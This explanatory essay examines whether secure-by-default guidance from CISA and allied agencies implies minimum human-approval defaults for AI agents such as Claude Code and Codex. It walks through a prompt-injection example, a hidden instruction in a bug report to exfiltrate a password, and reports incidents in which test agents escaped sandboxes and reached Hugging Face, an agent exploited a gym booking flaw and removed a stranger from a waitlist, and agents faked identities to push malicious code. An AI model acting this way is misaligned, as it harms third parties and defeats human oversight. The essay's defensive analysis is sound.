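# Secure-by-Default Principles and the Approval Settings of AI Agents

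## What is an approval setting, and what does "secure by default" ask of a vendor?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. Agent products usually have an approval setting that determines which actions need a person's consent. The approval default is that setting before the user or an administrator changes it. Since 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and allied agencies in other countries have told software makers to ship their products in a secure configuration, and in May 2026 six agencies applied that principle to AI agents. It remains open whether the principle implies a minimum level of human approval in agent products as shipped, and whether industry norms, procurement rules or law could keep vendors from loosening their defaults to compete.

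### One task under three settings

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug that charges some customers twice, and then to put the fix on the live site. The table shows how the job proceeds under a strict, a middle and a permissive approval setting.

| Step | Strict | Middle | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the bug report and the source code | runs | runs | runs |
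| Run the shop's tests to reproduce the fault | pauses | runs | runs |
| Download a newer version of a payment library | pauses | pauses | runs |
| Edit two source files | pauses | runs | runs |
| Run the tests again | pauses | runs | runs |
| Send the change to the company's shared code repository | pauses | pauses | runs |
| Deploy the change to the live site | pauses | pauses | runs |

Under the strict setting, the developer answers six prompts, three of them for steps that affect only the developer's own machine. The middle setting keeps only the other three, which are for steps that have effects beyond that machine. Under the permissive setting, the agent doesn't report to the developer until the new code is live.

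Commercial products come close to these simplified columns. In the Manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the program stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. An "accept edits" mode lets the agent change, move or delete files in its working directory without asking. A bypass mode skips nearly all prompts, and one of the flags that starts it contains the word "dangerously". OpenAI's Codex can be set to ask before any command outside a trusted set, to work freely inside a boundary and ask when it needs to cross it, or never to ask. The middle column above follows the second of these policies. Claude Code's accept-edits mode would also pause for the two test runs, so the middle setting differs between vendors.

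The boundary in the Codex example is a sandbox, a technical limit on the files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex's standard sandbox for local work keeps network access off until the user enables it. The download and everything after the second test run would therefore raise a prompt. The approval setting determines whether the agent asks before an action, while the sandbox limits what the action can touch once it runs. A user can combine a tight sandbox with a permissive approval setting, or the reverse.

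An attack makes the value of both clearer. Suppose the bug report arrived through the shop's public contact form, and below the complaint is a line ordering the reader to upload the shop's database password to an outside address. A human reader would ignore it, but an agent may obey. Security specialists call this prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them. Under the strict and middle settings, the upload would pause for approval because it needs the network, and the developer could refuse it if they read the approval prompt carefully enough to recognize the problem. Under the permissive setting, the agent would send the password unless a sandbox blocked the connection.

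An automated reviewer, meaning a model or rule set that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person, can answer the approval prompt. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to stem from hostile text. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate reviewer agent decides whether an action may cross the sandbox boundary, while the sandbox itself stays the same. Anthropic warns users that auto mode reduces prompts but does not guarantee safety.

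The two vendors currently differ on who reviews by default. Codex sends approval prompts to the user unless someone has chosen otherwise. Claude Code once did the same, and when Anthropic introduced the automated reviewer in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, developers had to enable it with a command-line flag. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every subscription plan if the model supports it. A developer who installs Claude Code today and keeps the default settings therefore leaves the routine decisions in the strict column to the classifier.

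Some approval prompts remain even in loose modes. No Claude Code mode automatically approves a command that would wipe a whole disk or home directory, although users of the bypass mode can turn this prompt off. Codex always asks before it calls a connected tool whose own description labels it destructive. (A destructive tool without the label would presumably not trigger this rule.) Each vendor has thus already picked out a few high-impact actions for its own product, meaning actions where a mistake does serious harm or is hard to reverse, such as deleting records or sending data outside. A minimum approval default would be a shared set of such actions for which every product in a class asks for consent as shipped, even if users can later turn the prompts off. For coding agents, the deployment step in the table is an obvious candidate.

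The vendor and the operator share responsibility for the approval setting. The vendor supplies the agent product and chooses its default approval setting. The operator, here the online shop, deploys and configures the product. The secure-by-default principle concerns how much of that configuration the vendor may leave to the operator.

### The idea of a safe default

That question is half a century old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) offered eight principles for designing protection into shared machines where many people kept their files. Two of them bear directly on approval settings.

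Their principle of fail-safe defaults holds that a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion. The system denies access by default, and the protection scheme lists the conditions for allowing it. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965, and defended it by comparing the effects of design mistakes. A faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should get in, and that person complains at once. If the mechanism works by exclusion, a fault tends to let in someone who should stay out, and in normal use nobody may notice. In a large system the designer will also have thought too little about some objects, so it is safer to refuse access to those by default.

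For agents, a fail-safe default is a configuration that denies or stops when permission is missing or the situation is uncertain. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, the program denies an action if Anthropic's server takes on its review but returns no verdict. The bypass mode instead runs nearly every action that no rule forbids, so rules that permit particular actions have no effect. Rules that forbid particular actions still hold, but a user who forgets to forbid something will learn of the omission late, which is the failure Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind.

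The other principle is psychological acceptability. The human interface should be easy enough that people routinely apply the protection correctly, and the protection should match users' mental picture of what they want to protect. Users who must translate that picture into a very different language will make errors. In approval settings, the two principles conflict. Fail-safe defaults favour a prompt wherever permission is in doubt, but a developer who faces a prompt at every test run may stop reading them. Saltzer and Schroeder gave no rule for settling such conflicts. They described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and said that when a design violates one, the designer should check that any trouble is accounted for or unimportant.

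Their glossary also defines a forerunner of the approval prompt, the "prescript," which is a rule that someone must follow before getting access to an object. Its purpose is to discourage abuse by creating an opportunity for human judgment about whether the access is needed. They distinguished protection from preventing mistakes, and saw little protective value in a mechanism that catches accidents but that a determined user can get around. By that standard, an approval setting that the agent or a stranger's files could rewrite would offer little protection. Claude Code partly guards against this. A settings file inside a project folder can put sessions into a mode that only plans, but not into auto or bypass mode, so downloading someone else's project does not turn on either of those modes.

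### From principle to government guidance

Saltzer and Schroeder addressed designers, while the agencies that took up the idea in 2023 addressed companies and argued about who should carry the burden of security. CISA and nine other agencies issued *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023) on 13 April 2023. The others were the National Security Agency, the FBI, the cyber authorities of Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany and the Netherlands, and two agencies from New Zealand. By CISA's count, eight more international bodies joined for an expanded edition in October 2023: two from Japan, one each from Norway, the Czech Republic, Israel, South Korea and Singapore, and a network of incident-response teams in the Americas.

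Secure by design is the guide's wider doctrine that makers should build security in from the start and answer for their customers' security outcomes. Secure by default is the part of it that requires products to protect users from common threats without any steps on their part. The October edition of CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* defines such products as "resilient against prevalent exploitation techniques out of the box without added charge". The definition covers only "prevalent" techniques, and the agencies do not expect a product to withstand every attack. They concede that even products built to their doctrine will still have vulnerabilities.

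The guide's three principles are that manufacturers should take ownership of customer security outcomes, embrace radical transparency and accountability, and lead from the top. The April edition set these out briefly. Hundreds of individuals, companies and trade associations sent comments, most often asking for more detail, so the October edition explained each principle and listed steps by which a manufacturer could demonstrate it. The agencies also strengthened their language in places. They had described security in April as "closer to the standard every customer should expect", but in October they called it a right that customers receive without negotiating or paying more. A new paragraph on artificial intelligence says that the guide also applies to manufacturers of AI systems and models, and that the three principles hold for all AI systems, although some practices may need modification.

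### What the guide asks vendors to do

Secure by default chiefly asks vendors to make a secure configuration the baseline. The product should turn on its most important protections by itself, and customers should not have to deal with the complexity of configuring it. In the full text, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre publishes as a co-author, the agencies reason that IT staff are often overloaded and have little time to work out what each setting means for security. They also recognise that vendors choose loose defaults because these make it easier for customers to use the features they want, though they also expose features that some customers never needed. To decide what should be on, the agencies suggest explicit threat modelling, in which the vendor writes down who might attack the product and how.

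Secure by default asks more of vendors on default passwords than on multi-factor authentication. Products should not ship with a password that every unit shares. Either the administrator sets a strong one during installation, or each device comes with its own. This removes the insecure state entirely. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code or a hardware key. The agencies had observed that many administrators of business systems did not protect their accounts this way. Their recommendation is titled "Mandate multifactor authentication (MFA) for privileged users", but its text asks only that the protection be opt-out rather than opt-in, and that the system keep prompting administrators until they enrol. Administrators can therefore still go without it. A minimum approval default is closer to the MFA recommendation than to the password rule,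 because it also sets the starting point and lets the user change it.

The agencies want manufacturers to strengthen default settings as they learn from break-ins. The agencies note that manufacturers sometimes respond to a break-in by explaining that the customer had not enabled some security feature. They want manufacturers to say instead whether the feature would have prevented the compromise, and then consider making it the default. By this reasoning, if a customer lost data while using an agent in a permissive mode, the vendor should say publicly whether a stricter default would have prevented the loss.

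Security must also come at no extra charge. The agencies compare it to seat belts, which manufacturers include in every new car. They object to what the industry calls the "SSO tax", a surcharge for connecting a product to single sign-on, which lets staff use one well-guarded login for many systems. Security logs should likewise come free and switched on, since many customers discover their value only after an incident. A plain approval prompt meets this demand, as it takes the user's time but costs no money. An automated reviewer is a less simple case because it runs on a model, which costs money. Some Claude Code accounts pay for the reviewing classifier's requests when the program sends them itself instead of relying on Anthropic's server. Under the agencies' text, that would seem to be a charge for a security feature, though they wrote it before such reviewers were on the market.

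The agencies say that every new setting adds to the burden on the user's attention. Ideally, the vendor would build the most secure choice into the product instead of offering a setting. Where configuration is necessary, the default should be broadly secure against common threats. Taken literally, this would remove the approval setting and leave an agent that asks before every command, which would lose much of its use. But the agencies also say that vendors should weigh each setting together with its business benefit, and that customers have a say in balancing security against operations.

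Where settings are necessary, vendors can bundle them into configuration templates, which set many options at once to suit an organisation's appetite for risk. The agencies give low, medium and high security as an example, though they admit it may be too simple. The modes of coding agents already work somewhat like templates. Anthropic also starts Claude Code sessions in Manual mode for organisations with its HIPAA configuration, named after the US health-privacy law, unless something else selects another mode.

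The agencies also say that products should make customers who leave the safe configuration "acutely aware" that they are raising the likelihood of compromise unless they put other controls in place. Customers can therefore leave it and compensate in other ways, as an operator arguably does by running an agent without prompts inside a tight sandbox. The agencies give similar advice on user roles. For example, a doctor may see all patient records and a scheduler only what appointments require, and the product should display a warning to anyone who departs from the recommended profile.

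The agencies say software should issue timely and repeated alerts while it is in an unsafe state. They compare this to a car's seat-belt chime, which keeps sounding until the belt is fastened. For example, a system might require a top-level administrator to acknowledge at each login that the account lacks multi-factor authentication, or disable key features until the administrator adds it. The agencies recognize the risk of alert fatigue, in which people stop noticing warnings because there are so many, and say there is room to innovate without causing it, but they do not explain how.

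The chime warns the user that the configuration is unsafe, whatever the software is doing, while an approval prompt concerns only a single action. An agent in a permissive mode could therefore sound a chime without ever showing a prompt. Claude Code has a less intrusive version of the chime, a status bar that displays the active mode throughout a terminal session. It also shows a one-time notice when the built-in default first starts a terminal session in auto mode. Whether the guide would require more depends on whether auto mode counts as an unsafe state, and because auto mode is now the default, a user who stays in it has not departed from the baseline. The demands for awareness and repeated alerts apply to departures from a baseline that the vendor sets, so a weak baseline weakens those demands.

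The agencies' proposal for documentation has the same dependence. Vendors have long published hardening guides, which start from an insecure product and list the steps to secure it. The agencies say these guides can be hard to find, assume expert readers, and sometimes require the customer to write extra software. Some are written by people who do not know how attackers work, so following them faithfully achieves little. The guides can even show attackers which weak points to try. The agencies say relying on them "simply doesn't scale" and want vendors to publish loosening guides instead. A loosening guide starts from a secure default and states the risk of each relaxation in language that a senior executive can use to decide whether the business should accept it. In the meantime, vendors should shorten their hardening guides, move the steps into the product as defaults, and supply scripts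 for the rest.

Documentation for coding agents is not clearly a hardening guide or a loosening guide. Anthropic's page lists what each mode runs without a prompt, and includes a warning about auto mode that would suit a loosening guide. It also gives the lines a developer must add to a settings file to make every session start in Manual mode. Those lines serve as a short hardening guide if a person's review is safer than the classifier's, but as a loosening guide if the classifier does better than a tired developer. The 2023 doctrine cannot be used to settle which is the case, because it rests on the assumption that someone knows which configuration is secure.

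The agencies say manufacturers should gain that knowledge through field tests. Manufacturers should observe how customers deploy the product and check whether customers implement the hardening guide correctly, whether the security features perform as expected, and whether those features resist real attacks. They can run the tests at the customer's site or through telemetry that respects privacy, and they may wish to join with customers in exercises where a friendly team attacks the system. They should then use the results to revise the defaults.

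Vendors should then publish statistics on how customers configure the product. The examples are the share of customers and administrators who use multi-factor authentication, the continued use of unsafe old protocols, the percentage of customers on the latest version, and the permissions that accounts hold but never use. For agents, the equivalents would be the share of sessions in each approval mode and the proportion of prompts that users refuse. These figures would let outsiders judge whether an approval default protects anyone or whether most users switch away from it on the first day. This may be the most useful demand for approval settings, because it does not require prior agreement on which default is right.

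### The standing of the guide

The guidance is voluntary. The agencies "urge" and "encourage" software manufacturers to follow it, and they advise customers to ask their suppliers hard questions. They state in a disclaimer that the guide does not automatically serve as a regulatory document. They also acknowledge that the changes may raise development costs, that small manufacturers may struggle with many of them, and that few companies could adopt the whole list at once. CISA later invited companies to sign a voluntary public pledge.

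The October 2023 text carries no mark of later revision or withdrawal, but the programme behind it has weakened. CISA's web pages for its April 2023 press release, *U.S. and International Partners Publish Secure-by-Design and -Default Principles and Approaches*, and for its October release now carry banners warning that archived material may not reflect current policy or programmes. The banners apply to the announcements, not to the guide itself. In April 2025 Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the two senior advisers who led the initiative, left the government, and Cybersecurity Dive judged the campaign's future to be in doubt. *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that they had since started a software safety organisation. Others have also adopted the vocabulary. In July 2026 the Center for Internet Security,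 a non-profit, and the industry forum SAFECode released a new version of their own guide to assessing software security, with more on AI (CIS, 2026), but it does not amend the agencies' text.

### The 2023 guidelines for AI systems

A month after the October edition, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA issued a companion text for AI, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Twenty-three organisations signed it (CISA, 2023), and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors. The guidelines are mainly for providers of AI systems, including those who build on another company's model. They say providers should take responsibility for security outcomes further down the supply chain because users typically lack the visibility or expertise to understand the risks of the AI systems they use, which is a sharper reason than the joint guide gives.

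The guidelines' advice on defaults largely repeats the joint guide's. Where settings exist, the provider should make the most secure option the default, and ideally the only option. But the guidelines go further in three ways that matter for agents. Providers should explain riskier capabilities to users and require them to opt in. If an AI component needs to trigger actions, such as changing files or sending output to outside systems, the provider should restrict the possible actions and add fail-safes where necessary. And when a system can pass data to an outside service, suitable controls include making users log in and confirm before the system sends potentially sensitive information.

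That last example is effectively an approval prompt for one kind of high-impact action, though the agencies present it as a possible control, not a requirement for every product. The opt-in rule could matter more, because if acting without a person's consent counts as a riskier capability, a vendor who follows the guidelines would ship the agent with prompts on and let users turn them off. Auto mode in Claude Code met that standard at launch but no longer does, unless the automated reviewer removes the extra risk. The guidelines list prompt injection as a threat specific to systems of this kind, but they do not specify which capabilities are riskier, and they came out before agents that edit, send and deploy were common products.

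## What have CISA and its allies said about AI agents?

By the spring of 2026, agents that edit, send and deploy were on general sale, and the agencies addressed them directly. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. CISA produced it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Australian Cyber Security Centre, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that houses the Australian centre, hosts the text.

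### The joint guidance of May 2026

The agencies wrote for government, critical infrastructure and industry, especially organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents built on large language models. They sort the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, dependencies among agents and tools, and difficulty tracing who or what caused an action. They illustrate these risks with short invented scenarios. In one, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

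The recommendations are ordered by stage of an agent's life cycle, from design and development to deployment and operation. Each part begins with a note on which readers it is most relevant to. Six passages concern approval settings.

| Passage | What the agencies recommend | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight mechanisms | Build in points of human control, including mandatory approval for decision-making steps | Developers |
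| Resilience | Embed fail-safe defaults and containment | Developers and vendors |
| Accountability | Log the agent's actions by default | Developers and vendors |
| Progressive deployment | Widen access and autonomy in phases | Vendors and operators |
| Secure by default | Have agents stop and escalate to a person when a situation is uncertain | Vendors and operators |
| Human in the loop | Require human approval before high-impact actions | Vendors and operators |

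The agencies do not define the three groups. A company that builds and sells a coding agent is presumably both developer and vendor, so every row of the table applies to it in some capacity. In the notes on the last three passages, the agencies suggest that developers consult the advice to make sure their applications *can* implement it. A product that has an approval feature but ships with it switched off would meet that suggestion. The second and third rows, on fail-safe defaults and logging, come closest to prescribing how a product should be configured when it ships, but neither mentions approval.

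### Stopping when uncertain

Under the heading "Secure by default", the agencies say that safe defaults support security "should degradation occur", and they make three recommendations. Configurations should fail safe by default, which requires agents to stop and escalate to human reviewers in uncertain scenarios. Error handling and failover should reduce the impact of system failures. Agents should degrade gracefully, keeping some functions when others break.

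This is a narrower idea than the one CISA and its partners set out under the same name in 2023, which was that a product should resist common threats from the moment a customer switches it on. The 2026 passage is about what an agent does when something goes wrong, so it is closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. It doesn't cover the settings a user finds on first opening the product, or warnings for users who loosen them. The agencies address the advice to both vendors and operators, without specifying whether vendors should ship the product with this configuration or operators should set it after installation.

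The agencies do not explain what makes a scenario uncertain or who should identify one. A fixed rule could do so, for example by treating any command outside an approved list as uncertain. The model could instead flag its own uncertainty, but elsewhere in the guidance the agencies give reasons to distrust that method. They observe that developers typically train language models to produce output that people rate highly, not to identify when a question falls outside the model's knowledge, so models fill gaps with plausible inventions. Prompt injection makes the method even less reliable, because an agent that mistakes a line in a bug report for its user's instruction may upload the password file without registering any uncertainty.

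### Approval before high-impact actions

The "Human in the loop" passage says that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. It says they should prevent agents from carrying out high-impact actions without prior human approval. They should also classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and match the safeguards to each class.

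The agencies use slightly softer wording for their three examples, which are resetting a system, sending traffic out of the organisation's own network (network egress) and deleting critical records. For these and other actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, they recommend "review or approval checkpoints". This could be read as allowing a review that isn't a prompt a person can refuse, although a review after the deletion would be of little use. The agencies ask for human approval without that alternative for only one specific action, deleting logs or audit records. Operators should hold any such request until a person has reviewed and approved it. That rule would have stopped the second half of the insider's request to the patching agent.

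Network egress is by far the broadest of the three examples. In the online shop's bug fix, it would cover the same three steps that already need approval under the middle setting. But an agent that reads web pages sends traffic out every time it opens one. Taken literally, the example would require a checkpoint for each page, so an operator would have to identify the connections where an error would be serious. The agencies offer the classification by impact and reversibility for this purpose, but they don't give a worked example of it.

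The agencies see a place for automated reviewers. Their deployment measures include a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before execution. For developers and vendors, they propose that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that high-stakes actions require human approval as well as the agents' consensus. Software may therefore replace human review for moderate-stakes actions, but only supplement it for high-stakes ones. The agencies do not specify how to distinguish moderate from high stakes.

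The phrase "system designers or operators" means that the agent must not choose its own approval points, but it leaves open whether the company that makes the product or the company that runs it should choose them. If the designer sets none, the operator has to set them, and the agencies do not say that the designer's omission would be a fault in the product.

### Autonomy in steps, and the advice on low-risk tasks

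In "Progressive deployment", the agencies recommend a phased rollout. An agent starts with limited access, perhaps in a sandbox or with a restricted set of functions, and gains independence as evaluations justify it. If it fails, the organisation reduces that independence. The aim is to limit risk until operators and users understand the product's limits. This bears on defaults, because an agent that starts in its most permissive setting has no further independence to gain. However, the agencies describe these steps as part of a customer's deployment and do not recommend a starting setting for products as shipped.

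It is unclear whether the agencies think organisations should ever give agents riskier tasks. In the introduction, they say that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". In the conclusion, they advise deploying agents incrementally, beginning with clearly defined low-risk tasks, which suggests that riskier ones could follow. The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), keeps the restriction to low-risk tasks and urges organisations to adopt agents "cautiously", a word the Australian text lacks at that point. In a blog post that New Business reprinted, the UK's NCSC repeated the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

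The advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks fits poorly with how agents are sold and used. The agencies open by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work. Coding agents can change a company's source code and publish it, which is not a low-risk task for a shop that takes payments through its site. An operator that followed the advice literally would have to leave much of what it had bought unused. The advice also seems inconsistent with the passage on human approval, because an agent limited to low-risk tasks should not need to reset systems or delete critical records.

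One way to reconcile the two is to treat approval as a way to stop a low-risk task from becoming a higher-risk one. The guidance supports this reading, since the agencies tell developers in the passage on oversight mechanisms to make sure that agents approved for low-risk tasks "cannot autonomously progress into higher-risk activities". On this view, the important prompts are those that appear when an agent goes beyond its task, and the risk of the task as the user described it is a poor guide to where to place them.

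### What the guidance omits

The agencies do not list the approvals that a product must request by default. Their examples are for organisations deciding where to place their own checkpoints. The agencies make no separate recommendations for different kinds of product, such as coding agents or shopping assistants, and do not name consumers among their intended readers. Default settings matter most to people who install an agent at home, because they have no risk-assessment process or security team.

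The guidance also has no means of enforcement. The agencies "recommend" throughout, and in their disclaimer they describe the material as general, warn against relying on it as legal advice, and decline responsibility for losses that result from following it. In its announcement of the guidance, CISA listed limits on access, layered defences, identity management, "robust oversight mechanisms", threat modelling and monitoring, but did not mention human approval or defaults.

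The agencies call human oversight an essential prerequisite, and advise organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency until standards mature. They acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, but do not discuss how reviewers should keep up or how many requests a person can judge properly in a day.

### The Australian notices

ASD returned to the subject twice in the following months, each time after an incident. ASD (2026) published a notice on 24 July about a test at OpenAI. The company was using a benchmark to measure the maximum hacking ability of a group of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. To get the solution, the models left their test environment and reached the internet, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted. They then accessed the systems of Hugging Face,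 a platform where researchers share AI models and data. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that restrict such activity in its products, and ASD cautioned that the test did not reflect normal deployment.

In response, ASD advised a "Secure-by-Design approach" with eight elements, including minimal permissions, human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and autonomy that increases only as confidence and assurance mature. It said organisations should establish clear approval points for higher-risk activities and be able to review, audit and where necessary reverse what an agent does. ASD marked the notice as written for businesses and government. In 2023 the same term referred to the duties of manufacturers, but here it refers to steps for the organisations that adopt agents, and ASD does not ask vendors to ship any of them as a default. ASD also tells organisations to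 *begin* with lower-risk uses and then expand, which agrees with the conclusion of the May guidance but not with its introduction.

The August notice is the only one of these statements that ASD also marked for "Individuals & families". It concerned a much smaller incident, which Sharma (2026) recounts from an ABC News report in *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot*. An employee of an Australian AI company asked an agent to book him into a popular morning gym class. The agent was OpenClaw, a platform that can run on different companies' models and was running Anthropic's Claude. It found a flaw in the gym's booking software and used it to reserve classes earlier than the system should have allowed, by months according to Sharma and by weeks according to *Week in review* (2026) from AUSCERT, an Australian computer emergency response team. The agent also removed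 another customer from a waiting list. According to ASD (2026), the user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it.

Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task, and Sharma notes that AI companies present such errands as suitable for agents. The user would have complied with the agencies' limit. The problem arose when the agent moved from making a booking to a different kind of action, exploiting a flaw and changing a stranger's place in a queue. ASD connected the incident to the risk of misaligned goals in the May guidance, where an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves its objective but conflicts with what the user meant.

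The case supports requiring approval for irreversible actions that affect other people, but the wording of the prompt matters. A prompt could have described the same action as removing another customer from the list or as sending a request to the gym's website. The first wording would have given the user a clear chance to refuse, but the user would probably have approved the second, since they wanted the agent to send a request.

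ASD leaves it to users to limit and supervise their agents. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and keep a human in the loop to review, approve and monitor their actions, particularly where other users or third-party services may be involved. ASD advises organisations that run websites to scan their software for weaknesses and authenticate the people who use it. The article reports no corresponding advice for the makers of agents. Users can review and approve an agent's actions in this way only if the product offers an approval setting, and newcomers are likely to do so only if that setting is already on.

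### The British interim advice

The NCSC published practical advice in a blog post on 20 August 2026 and is preparing formal guidance to replace it, according to Mascellino (2026) in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice followed several incidents. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) describes one in which agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created false online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. A human maintainer caught the attempt. The institute had switched off safeguards against misuse and let the agents use the open internet, so ordinary customers should not expect this behaviour.

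The advice is that an organisation should decide how much independence an agent needs and how much risk to accept before it selects controls. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, describes the NCSC's three levels of oversight, in which a person approves actions before they occur (human in the loop), watches and can intervene (human on the loop), or does not review the agent's work (human out of the loop). For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends keeping human oversight alongside technically enforced controls and naming the people responsible for what the agent does. Under this approach the operator chooses the approval setting for each use, whereas a default is chosen in advance by the vendor for everyone.

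The NCSC also warns against relying only on the safeguards built into a model or the software around it, because attackers may bypass them and they may prove inadequate where the stakes are high. An organisation should tell an agent when to stop and seek approval, but the agent can lose those instructions during a long task. When the text exceeds what the model can work from at once, the software may drop an important constraint as it compresses the earlier material. Turner quotes the NCSC's conclusion, "do not rely on prompting alone". A user who types "ask me before you delete anything" has therefore not reliably changed the approval setting, because the request is only part of the text that the model reads. A setting enforced by the surrounding software does not depend on what the model retains.

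For this reason the NCSC puts most weight on the sandbox. In Turner's account agents should always operate inside one, while Mascellino ties the advice on robust sandboxes to higher-risk deployments. Where possible the sandbox should deny network connections by default and permit only those that the task requires. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists four levels of restriction:

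1. unrestricted internet access;
2. access to an approved list of destinations;
3. access to the AI model's own service and nothing else;
4. no external access, with the model running inside the sandbox.

If an agent needs the internet and an approved list gives too little control, the organisation can route its traffic through a proxy, a program that holds communications outside the agreed boundary until a person approves them. This is an approval prompt outside the agent. It covers far fewer actions than a coding agent's prompts in a strict setting, but the agent cannot skip it by misjudging its own instructions. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in such controls too, and advises several layers of isolation and a way to halt all activity at once.

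All this advice is about deployment. The NCSC addresses organisations that build the environments in which agents run with significant autonomy, and "deny by default" describes how they should configure those environments. A vendor that runs agents for customers on its own servers is building such an environment, so the advice applies to it there. The NCSC does not tell vendors which approval setting a product should have when a customer installs it, though OpenAI's Codex already has a comparable default for network access when it works locally.

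### The American practices on agents that exceed their instructions

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices for the kind of incident that had prompted the British and Australian statements. Townsend (2026) gave the subject its popular name in the title *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, but the agencies call such an event an "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence. They define an SI agent broadly, as any system that combines a generative model with software and tools so that it can carry out actions towards a goal.

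A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so the agencies exclude harm caused primarily by prompt injection. That would rule out the password theft in the online shop. The gym booking could qualify if removing a stranger from a waiting list counts as significant, because no one had told the agent to do it.

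Under the first practice, on technical controls, organisations should limit an agent's access to what its task requires, restrict its network connections to a strict list where possible, state the task's limits in its instructions, and build mechanisms that can quickly block or terminate it. They should design these controls assuming that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". None of the practice's ten measures requires a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. The agencies rely instead on containment and rapid interruption, which suits tests where an agent works for long periods with little supervision. Later practices cover monitoring, evidence, shutdown, checks on containment before an agent resumes work, and reports to affected parties, the government and the public.

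The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies add that they "may also apply to deployers". Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes a particular concern with unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the practices the federal government's most detailed security guidance on sandboxes for model tests. They apply in the developer's laboratory, before the product takes the form customers buy, and they set no approval default for that product.

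More recent official statements are about attackers' use of AI agents. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, from November 2026, is about protecting organisations from attacks that use agent frameworks built for hacking. CISA then issued guidance on containing AI-driven intrusions, which Eddy (2026) reported on 3 December in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*. Both deal with defending networks against other people's agents, not with the settings of the agents an organisation buys for itself.

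## Does "secure by default" imply a minimum level of human approval?

The agencies have not told vendors which approvals an agent must request as shipped. A minimum would therefore have to follow from the general principle, and the most direct argument for one has five steps:

1. A product should resist prevalent threats as shipped, with no steps by the user.
2. Prompt injection and unintended harmful actions are prevalent threats to agents.
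3. A permissive approval default leaves users exposed to these threats unless they change it.
4. A vendor who ships a permissive default with no other protection therefore breaches the doctrine.
5. So the approval default must include human approval.

### Which threats does the doctrine cover?

The first step restates the 2023 definition, but what it covers depends on what counts as a threat. CISA and its partners define secure by design as reasonable protection against "malicious cyber actors" who try to gain access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. A footnote likewise limits the word "safety" to protection from malicious cyber activity. Prompt injection qualifies because someone planted the hidden instruction to misuse the agent, but there is no attacker when an agent does damage through a misunderstanding.

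Anthropic (2026) described such a case in March, when NIST asked for comments on the security of agents. A user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and the emails from a certain person, meaning only emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes all that fit either. Nothing malfunctioned and the agent stayed within its permissions. Anthropic argued that NIST's frameworks have no category for this kind of failure, and the 2023 guide has the same gap. In the May 2026 guidance, ASD and its partners partly fill this gap by covering risks that arise from an agent's own behaviour and by naming Secure by Design among the established principles that organisations should apply to AI. Step 2 therefore needs both documents if it is to include unintended harm.

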